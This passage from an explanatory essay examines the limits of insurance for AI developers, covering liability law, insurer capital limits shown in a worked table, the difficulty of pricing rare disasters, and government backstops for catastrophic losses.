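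An insurer doesn't have to tell the public what it learns about a developer. Outsiders might see that the developer is insured, and perhaps the price, but not the faults the insurer found. A law could require insurers to report serious faults to a regulator. Developers might then hide more from insurers, so the law would also need penalties for withholding information.

Insurance also depends on liability. If courts don't hold a developer responsible for a harm, its insurer pays nothing and has no reason to prevent the harm. Koivula and Tlaie therefore call for strong liability laws alongside insurance. A law that protects certified developers in court gives insurers less reason to be careful, because it reduces the losses they could face.

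### Losses larger than an insurer can pay

An insurer with $10 billion can't lose $100 billion. The table shows how this affects its incentives, assuming a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year and an insurer that would use everything it has to pay claims.

| Damage from the disaster | Average yearly loss to society | Average yearly loss to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
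| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the measure saves society an average of $500 million a year, it is worth buying. But it saves the insurer only $5 million a year, so the insurer won't insist on it. The developer's owners also have a reason to be careful because they could lose their own investment, but they would have that reason without insurance.

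Competition could make this worse, because developers would save money by choosing the insurer least able to pay. An insurer with only $1 billion would lose $1 million a year on average to the same disaster, so it could charge a tenth of what the larger insurer would need. The law would therefore have to set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers held enough capital to provide it.

Rare disasters also give insurers little chance to learn. A disaster with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year has a 95% chance of not happening in 50 years. An insurer that wrongly puts the yearly chance at one in 10,000 will probably look right throughout that time and win business from more careful rivals. Its managers may have retired before anyone finds out. Insurance should work much better for frequent, moderate harms, such as data leaks or faulty code, where claims arrive soon enough to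 correct a bad estimate.

Insurers may not want to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues report that some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and the researchers urge governments to decide quickly. Koivula and Tlaie think the risks of AI are harder to insure than those of cars because they are global and can affect many people at once. For example, a flaw in a widely used model could produce claims against thousands of companies in the same week.

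A government could cover losses above the insurer's limit and charge developers for doing so. If private insurance covered the first $10 billion of a possible $1 trillion loss, a fair charge would be $990 million a year if the yearly chance of disaster were one in 1,000, but $99 million if it were one in 10,000. Someone would have to estimate that chance, and the developer would save $891 million a year if the estimate were the lower of the two.
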